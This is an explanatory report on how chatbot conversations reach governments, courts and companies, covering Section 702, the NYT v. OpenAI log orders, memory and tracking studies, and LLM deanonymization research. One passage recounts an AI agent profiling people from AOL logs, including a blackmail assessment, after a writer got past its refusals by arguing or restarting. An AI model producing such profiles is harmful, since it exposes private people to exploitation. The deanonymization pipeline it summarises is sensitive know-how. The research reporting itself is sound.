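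Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches Section 702 data for information about an American. *Section 702*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defends the present rule. It argues that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax return from the tax authority in a tax fraud case. The FISC has accepted this legal argument four times. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, added the practical argument that agents often search early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause.

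The tax comparison is weaker than it looks, because tax returns are also subject to strict secrecy rules, and the FBI usually needs a court order to use one in a case unrelated to tax. The government obtains Section 702 messages without a warrant because the target is a foreigner abroad, which is a poor reason for reading them to learn about someone in the United States. Wray's objection is harder to answer, because a warrant could be slow or impossible to get when the FBI is searching mainly to protect someone, such as a possible victim of hacking. In 2025 the FBI estimated that 786 of its search terms were of this kind. An exception for victims might solve much of this problem. About half of all the search terms, 3,934, belonged to people already under FBI investigation, which is the situation warrants are meant for.

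Courts also disagree. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled in United States v. Hasbajrami that the government normally needs a warrant for these searches. No court had ruled this way before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The judge still let the evidence stand because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, and the case went back to the appeals court.

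### Whether AI companies count as providers

The government can send a directive only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024 the term covered telephone companies, services that let people send and receive messages, services that store or process data for the public, and other communication providers with access to messages. The 2024 law added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but excluded homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

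Congress added this wording after the surveillance courts ruled that an unnamed company fell outside the old definition. Goitein said it reached a "dizzying range" of businesses, because almost any firm that services computers or offers wireless internet has access to such equipment. The Justice Department promised senators to use it only for the type of company in the court case, but the promise is not in the statute.

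No published ruling or official statement settles whether a chatbot company is a provider, but the older wording probably covers most of them. ChatGPT processes what members of the public send it and stores their conversations, which is close to the plain meaning of a public storage or processing service. Products such as OpenAI's shared team workspace also carry messages between people, as email does. Google was part of PRISM long before it had a chatbot. If a court decided that an AI company did not fit the older categories, the government could cite the company's servers and rely on the 2024 wording, despite what it promised the senators.

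A company could argue that a prompt is not a communication in the usual sense, because the user is writing to the company's machine and not to another person, but the government would probably win. American wiretap law defines an electronic communication as a transfer of writing, images or data, and does not require a human recipient. The company's argument would still be a serious one, since lawmakers wrote the older categories with carriers and storage firms in mind. The public might not find out the result for years, because the FISC would hear the case in secret and companies may report national security demands only in broad numerical ranges.

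If the definition does cover chatbots, foreigners are the most exposed. ChatGPT's weekly users number more than three times the population of the United States, so most of them live elsewhere. Few would interest the NSA, but foreign intelligence includes information that bears on American foreign policy, so a foreign official who drafts a negotiating position with an American chatbot could be an attractive target without being suspected of wrongdoing.

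Incidental collection would also pick up fewer American correspondents from chatbot accounts than from email accounts. An email account contains messages from the target's correspondents, some of whom may be American, while a chatbot account contains mostly the target's own words and the chatbot's replies. Chats could still include information about Americans, for example when a target pastes in an American colleague's letter and asks how to answer it.

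Encryption protects chatbot conversations less than it protects messaging. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, notes that a company cannot hand over the contents of messages encrypted so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Most chatbot companies need readable text to produce an answer, so what they could give the government depends heavily on how long they keep that text, although a directive can also cover communications in transit.

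### The lapse and the fight over renewal

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Congress first extended the deadline by ten days. Congress then extended it to June. By then the argument over warrants had become tied up with a dispute about who should run the intelligence agencies. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked in housing finance, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, and Democratic support for renewal collapsed. A House vote failed, and the law lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

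The collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the 2008 law keeps existing court authorisations and directives in force until they expire. According to lawmakers and congressional staff, the FISC had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026. Companies must therefore still comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. In a similar case in 2008, the FISC held that it could enforce a directive issued under the temporary law even though that law had expired.

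An AI company that had received no directive by 12 June might argue that the government can no longer give it one. The government could reply that the March authorisation is still valid and allows new directives. No public decision has addressed either argument.

The Brennan Center calculates that the authorisation runs out on 17 March 2027. The government would then need an individual court order, based on probable cause, for most of the surveillance it now carries out under Section 702. It could not get orders for some 350,000 targets, and many of them would not meet the standard, since a person can have useful information without being a foreign power's agent. In June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order could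 subject surveillance of foreigners to less judicial oversight than Section 702 does.

Supporters want Congress to restore the law before the new members elected in November take their seats. They include Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the House and Senate intelligence committees (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In a fact sheet on the programme, Himes conceded that the FBI had a "poor record of compliance" but pointed to more than 50 reforms made in 2024. The government says Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That figure suggests the programme is useful, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from searching for Americans without a warrant.

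Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. They want a warrant rule, and they want the government to stop buying personal data from brokers. On 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and no renewal had passed by early December.

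The FISC's March order was also still secret in early December, though Cotton and Warner had asked the government in April to publish it within 15 days. Members of the intelligence committees can read such opinions, but most voters and nearly all of the people whose messages the NSA collects cannot.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that even the critics' main proposal, a warrant requirement, would give most of those people no new protection, because it would cover only Americans. A foreigner abroad has to rely on the targeting rules and on a 2022 executive order, which lets people in approved countries ask for a review of how American agencies handled their data.

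## What a language model can work out about a person: the experiments

The telegrams that the NSA copied in New York became far more useful once a computer could search them for a name. A language model can also read what someone has written and describe the writer, including details the writer never mentioned. Researchers have tested this on chat histories, forum posts and interviews, and found that accuracy varies widely with the kind of fact being inferred.

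### The notes ChatGPT keeps

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users*, reported for the magazine Futurism that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in a recent study without being told to. That study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), analysed the ChatGPT histories of only 80 people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under EU data protection law and donated it to the researchers. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and 58 were men.

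Sixty-five participants had memories in their histories, 2,050 in total. To find out which ones users had asked for, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" or "note that". These appeared in only 84 cases, or 4%, and the researchers attributed the rest to ChatGPT. This method misses requests in other words or languages, but a larger study had almost the same result. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search, which covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, found no request behind 95% of the memories. OpenAI tells users in its help pages that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

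Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents. It labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% as containing the categories that the law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. More than half of the participants had at least one memory with data in these categories. The 28% is the least reliable number in the study. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories, their labels matched the model's only 74% of the time on average. The share that contains personal data under EU law is probably much higher, because the law counts any information relating to an identifiable person, and a memory belongs to an account that usually has an email address.

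The model also found psychological content in 52% of the memories. Some of it was intimate, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions and another's loneliness despite having friends and family. But 73% of the psychological entries recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal, and only 14% recorded an emotion. The phrase "detailed psychological profiles" therefore overstates what is often a list of things people want help with.

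Most of the memories also involved little inference. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been shopping for someone else.

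OpenAI says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information without being asked, but both studies found that it sometimes did. Zaman and Hoque counted health information in 41% of memories, but most of those entries gave only background such as age or occupation, and their model rated 82% of all memories as posing no privacy risk. Their figures hardly support their claim that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest material, since 3.63% of memories and 3.62% of conversations fell into the two highest risk categories. They are more convincing when they argue that memories can become outdated. For example, if a person asks about a cough in March, the memory may still describe someone with a persistent cough in June.

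Both studies looked at the older "saved memories", which ChatGPT writes during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, which the company expanded in June 2026. This system runs in the background, combines information from many conversations and updates it over time, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of what it has stored. The share of memories that users explicitly request has probably fallen further, and the notes on each person may now be more coherent than those in the studies.

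### From ordinary text to personal facts

Someone who complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, which is known for that traffic rule. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that language models could use such clues in online text to infer attributes such as a writer's location, occupation and income. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues note in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise. The main change was that the work cost less. In 2025 Yuntao Du and colleagues divided the work among four AI agents and reported 85–92% accuracy in extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts.

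Chat histories contain many such clues. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in the same four countries as the health study and found personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education, while only 1.5% explicitly stated age and 0.1% sexual orientation.

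Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues reported a much lower figure in *Chatbot Confessions*. They found private data in 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Their definition of private data was narrower and left out religion and politics. They also studied conversations that users had chosen to share through a public link, and people are presumably less likely to share conversations that contain private information.

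Zaman and Garimella then tested what a model could infer without explicit statements. They removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3, a freely available model from 2024, to guess the age group, gender and country of 1,057 users.

Researchers score such guesses with two measures. Precision is the share of the guesses that are right. Recall is the share of the people in a group whom the method correctly finds. When Llama labelled a user as a woman, it was right 76% of the time, so its precision was 0.76. But it found only half of the women, so its recall was 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

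F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For women this gives a score of about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. Averaged over all users, the model scored 0.86 for country, compared with 0.52 for a simpler statistical method. It scored 0.76 for gender, compared with 0.64, and 0.51 for age group, compared with 0.48. When the model got a user's gender or country right, it typically needed only the first 5% of the user's history.

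Country was probably the easiest to guess because some clues are very hard to remove. Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, for example. Otherwise, the model relied heavily on stereotypes. It took technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It classified 165 of 360 women as men, placed about half of the Pakistanis in the wrong country, and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age group. A newer model would probably do better, but an investigator who trusted these guesses would repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of people.

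In the same study, 212 of the Indian users also donated their Google and YouTube histories, which allows a direct comparison with older forms of tracking. Chats were the best source for education (0.78, against 0.73 for Google searches), age and voting preference. Google searches were better for income and slightly better for gender, and YouTube searches were better for religion (0.83 against 0.71). Chats and search histories therefore seem roughly equal as sources of basic demographic facts, which is some evidence against the idea that chats reveal things about people that searches never did. The study did not test for motives, plans or family conflicts, where chats should have the advantage.

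According to Euronews (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected more than 62,000 chats from 668 American and British ChatGPT users for *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026). They trained a model to estimate five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, and the participants also took a standard psychological test. Euronews reported that AI could predict personality from the chats. Most investigators, however, would learn more from a single specific disclosure, such as a remark about a secret debt, than from these broad traits.

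Users can partly protect themselves by rewording their questions. Dash and colleagues built a tool that rephrases questions before the user sends them, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 questions, nearly all the new versions revealed less about the user, and most of the answers remained useful. This should help keep a habit out of ChatGPT's memory. It would protect users less from a determined reader of the full log, because the question still comes from the same account.

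### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Lermen and colleagues went beyond describing people and tried to name them. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts and removed links, names and other direct identifiers from the summary. An AI agent then searched the web for the person behind each summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and did not settle on an answer for the rest. So 90% of the names it gave were correct (its precision), and it correctly identified 67% of all the users (its recall). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

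They also tested the agent on real redacted interviews. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some details removed to protect them. The agent worked on 33 interviews in which the scientists discussed past research, and proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine to be correct but could not be certain.

For larger tests they replaced the web search with a fixed procedure:

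1. Extract. A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the revealing details, such as jobs, cities and hobbies.
2. Search. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the most similar profiles in a large pool.
3. Reason. A stronger model compares the best candidates and chooses one or none.
4. Calibrate. The system ranks its matches by confidence, so that the user can keep only the safest ones.

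| Test | Pool of candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | About 89,000 | 45% |
| Match a person's posts in one Reddit film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Match a person's older Reddit comments to newer ones, at least a year apart | 10,000 | About a third |

An older statistical method found almost nobody in any of these tests. The result for film forums was weak, but there the system saw only opinions about films. At 90% precision, it found 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People who write more are much easier to identify, and regular chatbot users write a lot.

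People who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so recall would probably be lower for careful users. But the researchers used models such as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since surpassed.

There is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the method as an intelligence agency might. In the tests above, every account had a match in the pool. In practice, most accounts might not have one. Suppose that a share *p* of the accounts has a match. Then:

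precision = *p*T ÷ (*p*T + *p*M + (1 − *p*)F)

Here T is the share of matchable accounts that the method names correctly, M is the share of matchable accounts that it names wrongly, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts that it names anyway. If T is 50% and M and F are each 5%, then 91% of the names it gives are right when every account has a match, 50% when one account in ten does, and 9% when one in a hundred does.

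Lermen and colleagues reply that an attacker can choose to name only the surest matches. They estimate that one version of their system would still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match, and wrongly matching even one of those would have reduced the precision to about 4%. The system must have matched none of them at that level of confidence, which is impressive but does not show that it would make no mistakes among millions.

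AI companies seldom need this method to identify their own users, since they often have an email address or payment details. It matters more when a company or researcher shares chat logs with the names removed. It could also link a ChatGPT user to an anonymous forum account they never mentioned.

### An AI agent reads the AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released more than 20 million searches by about 650,000 people, with their names replaced by numbers. Copies have circulated ever since. In 2026 an online writer gave some of these logs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and asked it to summarise five to ten people at a time. The writer chose people with many searches and did not read the logs until Claude had finished.

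Claude produced reports in the style of an intelligence file, with headings, supporting evidence and levels of confidence. One described a married woman in Texas and listed her probable age, her church, a recent operation and signs of an online romance. It also assessed how someone might blackmail her. The writer made ordinary requests and used no special software. Claude sometimes refused, and the writer then argued with it or started again.

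The exercise illustrates how easily an AI agent can turn a log into a story about a person, but there was no way to measure whether the stories were true, because nobody knew the correct answers for most of the people. Claude had probably seen the famous leak in its training data, and it tended to assume that one person had made all the searches on an account that a family might have shared.

One report concluded that a user who searched for Catholic saints and gay male models had an inner struggle. A reader objected that the user might just be a pious gay Catholic. The report had added a conflict that the searches did not show. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but an AI agent could repeat it in thousands of files in an afternoon.

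### What a million profiles would cost

AI companies charge for this kind of work by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate below uses $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the prices Anthropic set in November 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5, a model capable of the AOL exercise. The total would change in proportion to the prices of the model used.

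1. Assume that a user sends 1,000 messages of 50 words in a year and receives 1,000 replies of 250 words. That makes 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the text in four batches, one for each quarter. This costs $2.00.
3. It writes 1,500 words of notes on each quarter, about 8,000 tokens in all. This costs $0.20.
4. It reads the four sets of notes, for $0.04, and writes a final profile of 1,500 words, for $0.05.

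The total is $2.29 per person, or $2.29 million for a million people, assuming fairly heavy use. The median user in Zaman and Hoque's study had sent 427 messages in total, which would lower the cost to about $1.14. Summarising only the user's own 50,000 words, and not the chatbot's replies, would cost about 38 cents.

A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read the same 300,000 words. Reading that much for each of a million users would take 10,000 full-time readers a year, not counting the time to write reports. The Stasi could have assigned 10,000 people to this only by taking them off other work, whereas many governments and thousands of companies could afford $2.29 million.

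The estimate leaves out the cost of obtaining the chats, which is the hardest part for anyone except the company that holds them. It also leaves out the cost of checking the profiles. If an official spent one hour verifying each profile, a million profiles would take 500 people a full year, and their wages would cost far more than the AI.

OpenAI's costs are probably well below these prices, since it runs its own models. It already maintains memories for hundreds of millions of users, and it says it recently cut the computing power this takes for free users by about four-fifths.

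### Who makes profiles, and for what

The experiments show that language models can build profiles of people from scattered text at low cost. Lermen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence because they could check the answers against known identities in most of their tests.

The memory studies and OpenAI's announcement show that a company also makes such profiles routinely, to serve its users. Dash told Gizmodo that the companies behind older platforms mainly wanted to sell advertisements, while a chatbot may need more information about people to converse with them effectively. The profiles' contents mostly fit this explanation. For example, the memory summary that Simon Willison obtained from ChatGPT in 2025 included a line rating 25% of his recent messages as "good interaction quality" and 7% as bad, which is useful for improving a product but of little interest to an intelligence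 agency.

None of these studies tested whether anyone uses the profiles as an intelligence agency would, by picking out a named person, searching for their weaknesses and passing the results to someone with power over them. Donated histories could not have shown this, because they don't record whether an employee or an official has looked up the donor. That evidence would have to come from internal access logs, court records or a whistleblower.

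But the same profile can serve both purposes. Zaman and Hoque give an example, with identifying details changed, in which ChatGPT's memory records that a user receives treatment for opioid addiction. This could help ChatGPT avoid suggesting a dangerous painkiller, but an employer or a prosecutor could also read and understand the same sentence without a language model.

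## How long chats are kept and who can read them: The New York Times v. OpenAI

When users delete a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI promises to erase it from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep most users' deleted conversations because of a lawsuit that didn't involve them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for building AI systems from millions of news articles without permission, and other newspapers and book authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had repeated their articles, and the evidence was in its users' conversations.

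### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, heard that OpenAI was deleting some conversations. She refused to make it keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that this would conflict with users' wishes and with privacy laws around the world. After the publishers asked again, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not told her whether it would keep such chats without an order.

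Someone who deleted a conversation on 14 May would have expected it to be gone by mid-June. OpenAI explained the change in a 5 June post, *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In it, the company's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the publishers' demand an overreach. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein.

The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, because Wang excluded Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May and OpenAI treated Edu the same way. OpenAI had nothing to preserve for businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because it never stores their prompts or the answers.

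OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, by agreement between the two sides. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said in October 2025 that this data dated from April to September, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open and use it, and only to meet legal obligations.

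An appendix to the agreement lists 89 web domains chosen by the publishers. Most belong to little-known news sites, but the list also includes the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald and the social network Parler. OpenAI searched for accounts associated with these domains and agreed to keep preserving their chats, wherever the users were. Searching for targets supplied by an opponent in a lawsuit is a small, public version of what an intelligence agency calls tasking.

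### Twenty million conversations

The chats that OpenAI had to hand over came from a different collection. They were a random sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, partly because it compresses old conversations and must decompress them before it can search their text.

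In October 2025 the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI proposed to search it with software and hand over only the conversations that mentioned the publishers or shared runs of words with their articles. The publishers and their expert had estimated that such conversations made up between 0.001% and 0.006% of the total, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. For the rest, classifiers (programs that sort text by topic or purpose) would count what people used ChatGPT for, and nobody outside OpenAI would read those conversations.

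Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November and refused to reconsider in December. She reasoned that even conversations without copied text mattered, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things. She also thought users had enough protection, because the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of stored conversations, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the material and what they could do with it.

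OpenAI (2025) appealed, calling this one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal trial court had ever ordered. It relied on a 2010 decision in which an appeals court faulted a judge for making defendants give thousands of wiretapped conversations to the financial regulator without first limiting them to relevant ones. Stein rejected the appeal on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review (2026) reported. He said the wiretap case was different because ChatGPT users had submitted their messages to OpenAI voluntarily. The same reasoning has long made it easier for American police to get records from companies. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That standard allows a judge to uphold a decision he would not have made himself.

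OpenAI's narrower plan would have exposed far fewer people, and it is hard to see why the publishers needed to read a stranger's questions about a divorce. But the plan also required them to trust OpenAI's account of what it could search. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content. In *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), a lawyer for the Daily News said OpenAI had been misrepresenting its search abilities. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. If the allegations are true, Wang had good reason not to leave the selection to OpenAI.

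By then she had ordered the company to produce another 88 million conversations. They predated a filter that OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from reciting books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, reported that OpenAI had only recently discovered them and that the two sides would discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential conference, but the people who wrote the conversations could not attend.

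OpenAI acknowledges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it has complied with the order for the 20 million chats. The copyright dispute continues. The US government sided with OpenAI in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*, 2026). In early November the publishers, who claim rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on whether either side could win without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

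### What "de-identified" means

OpenAI de-identified the 20 million conversations by removing or masking names, contact details and identifying numbers that would directly show whose they were. It told the court that the process was not designed to catch information that is private but not identifying, such as medical details, someone's finances or a company's source code.

This kind of cleaning is fairly simple in a spreadsheet, where the names are in one column, but any sentence in a conversation can identify the writer. If a woman told ChatGPT that she was the only midwife on her island and that her brother had just lost his seat on the council, software that searches for names and telephone numbers would find nothing to remove. Many islanders would still know who she was. Deleting every detail of this kind would leave very little of the conversation.

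OpenAI reminded the court that two New York Times reporters had identified a woman from her searches after the AOL leak of 2006. Newer experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that the risk of being identified has grown since then, at least for people who have written a great deal. But a random sample of 20 million conversations out of tens of billions should contain only one or two from most of the people in it, which makes those people harder to trace.

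The people who can read the chats in this case also have little reason to re-identify users. The protective order gives access only to the publishers' lawyers and experts, and OpenAI's access controls are meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant chats. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he could not imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. He is probably right, but users still depend mainly on the court's rules and the lawyers' good behaviour. The chats are only weakly anonymous, so a leak could still do harm.

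OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had refused to hand over its staff's chats with an internal tool built on OpenAI's models, citing journalists' right to protect their sources, and Wang had declined to order it to. The complaint has some merit, since a freelance journalist may have typed similar information about sources into the consumer version of ChatGPT. The freelancer probably never learned that a conversation was in the sample, and so had no chance to object in court as the Times did.

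### What a promise to delete is worth

OpenAI's policy allows it to keep a deleted chat longer when the law requires, so it did not break its written promise. Most companies' policies contain a similar exception. A court can therefore order a company to keep chats that a user has already asked it to delete, even in a dispute in which the user has no part.

Kriger was unimpressed by OpenAI's defence of its users, telling Bloomberg Law that a company with a real concern for privacy would not collect so much data. That is a little unfair, because many people want to return to old conversations. But he is right that a company can't produce what it has not kept. Short retention is only a partial defence, since Wang's first order made OpenAI keep data it would normally have deleted. The customers least exposed to the court's orders were those whose text OpenAI never stored.

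The procedure was much more open than surveillance under Section 702. Anyone could read the main orders and OpenAI's objections, and journalists reported each stage. The court had no interest in any particular user. But users had no say, and lawyers gained access to conversations from millions of people nobody suspected of wrongdoing.

### What companies keep in ordinary times

Apart from court cases, the main source on what companies do with chats is their own privacy policies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 documents from six American developers as they stood in May 2025, and added a change that Anthropic announced that August. The table gives the paper's findings for the consumer versions.

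| Company | Trains on chats by default | Lets users opt out | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Unclear from its policy | Not stated | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Five years, or 30 days for users who opt out of training |
| Google | Yes | Yes, though the route is unclear | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Meta | Yes | Not stated | As long as Meta thinks it needs them |
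| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | For a limited period |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely, unless the user deletes them |

King and colleagues count Amazon among the companies that train on chats by default. They base this on a notice in its chatbot, although its written policy does not mention AI training. They also concluded that all six companies seem to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly to investigate misuse or check quality. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. The companies generally don't train on business customers' data unless those customers agree.

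Google and OpenAI disclose that people may read chats to help improve their models. Google keeps reviewed chats for three years, separately from the user's account. It tells users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see, which is hard to follow when asking about a medical problem. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and addresses, before training.

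Policies have changed since the study, though not all in the same direction. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google would train its AI on photos and other material that people upload through Search unless they opt out. Some other services train only on data from users who give permission, and some now offer temporary chats that they don't use for training or memory. Axios argued that training is no longer the main question, because a company can also use a prompt to build a memory of someone, recommend content or choose an advertisement. Switching off training does not necessarily stop these other uses, though users may easily assume that it does.

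### Trackers and advertising

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested what 20 popular chatbot websites send to other companies. The researchers opened a new account on each site, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded their browser's traffic. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the test user's name and email, including encoded and scrambled versions.

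Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's web address or identifier. The address does not reveal what the user wrote, but it can link several pieces of data to the same chat. If the user has shared the chat publicly, anyone with the address may be able to open it.

Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, exposed much more. They use Microsoft Clarity, a tool that records what appears on visitors' screens to show website owners how people use their sites. Clarity therefore received the prompt and parts of the answer in readable text, along with the user's name and email. None of the three services named Clarity in its privacy policy.

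Better-known chatbots leaked information in less obvious ways. Claude's website put a word from the prompt, such as "pregnancy", in the page title. It also loaded a customer-support tool made by Intercom, which collects page titles automatically. The tool received the user's name and email as soon as the page opened, before the user asked for support. ChatGPT passed on the chat's identifier but no words from the prompt. Gemini and Meta AI did not contact any outside companies, but their owners run large advertising businesses, and Gemini sent the page title to Google's analytics service.

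Seven of the chatbots had a private mode. When Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test there, they did not see any chat text or identifying information go to outside companies. They tested each mode only once per chatbot, in Chrome, which does not block trackers as Safari and Firefox do, so the true amount of sharing could be lower than they measured. It could also be higher, because their method could not detect data that a chatbot company passes on from its own servers.

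*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, examines nine services' websites and the Android apps that eight of them offer. Six of the websites and three of the apps sent conversation addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with an identifier that could link them to a particular user. Some services gave conversations a permanent web address without access control, so a company that received the address through a tracker could read the whole conversation. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, which suggests that declining them prevents some tracking.

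Advertising is likely to increase this traffic. By early 2026 both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had begun to show ads, and OpenAI tested them on free users in the United States with Criteo, an advertising technology company. Advertisers want to know whether people who see an ad go on to buy the product, which normally requires tracking them from one website to another. OpenAI does not show advertisers its users' conversations, but an advertiser can still infer that someone who clicks on an ad for debt advice may be in debt.

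An intelligence agency would be alarmed if a customer-support company were receiving the subject lines of its files. For users, the more serious possibility is that fragments of their chats may reach data brokers, who sell to governments and other buyers. Neither team traced what the recipients did with the data, so neither showed that this happens.

### The CRISPR dispute

Businesses and researchers also worry that an AI company's own staff will use what customers tell its chatbot, especially now that AI companies do scientific research themselves.

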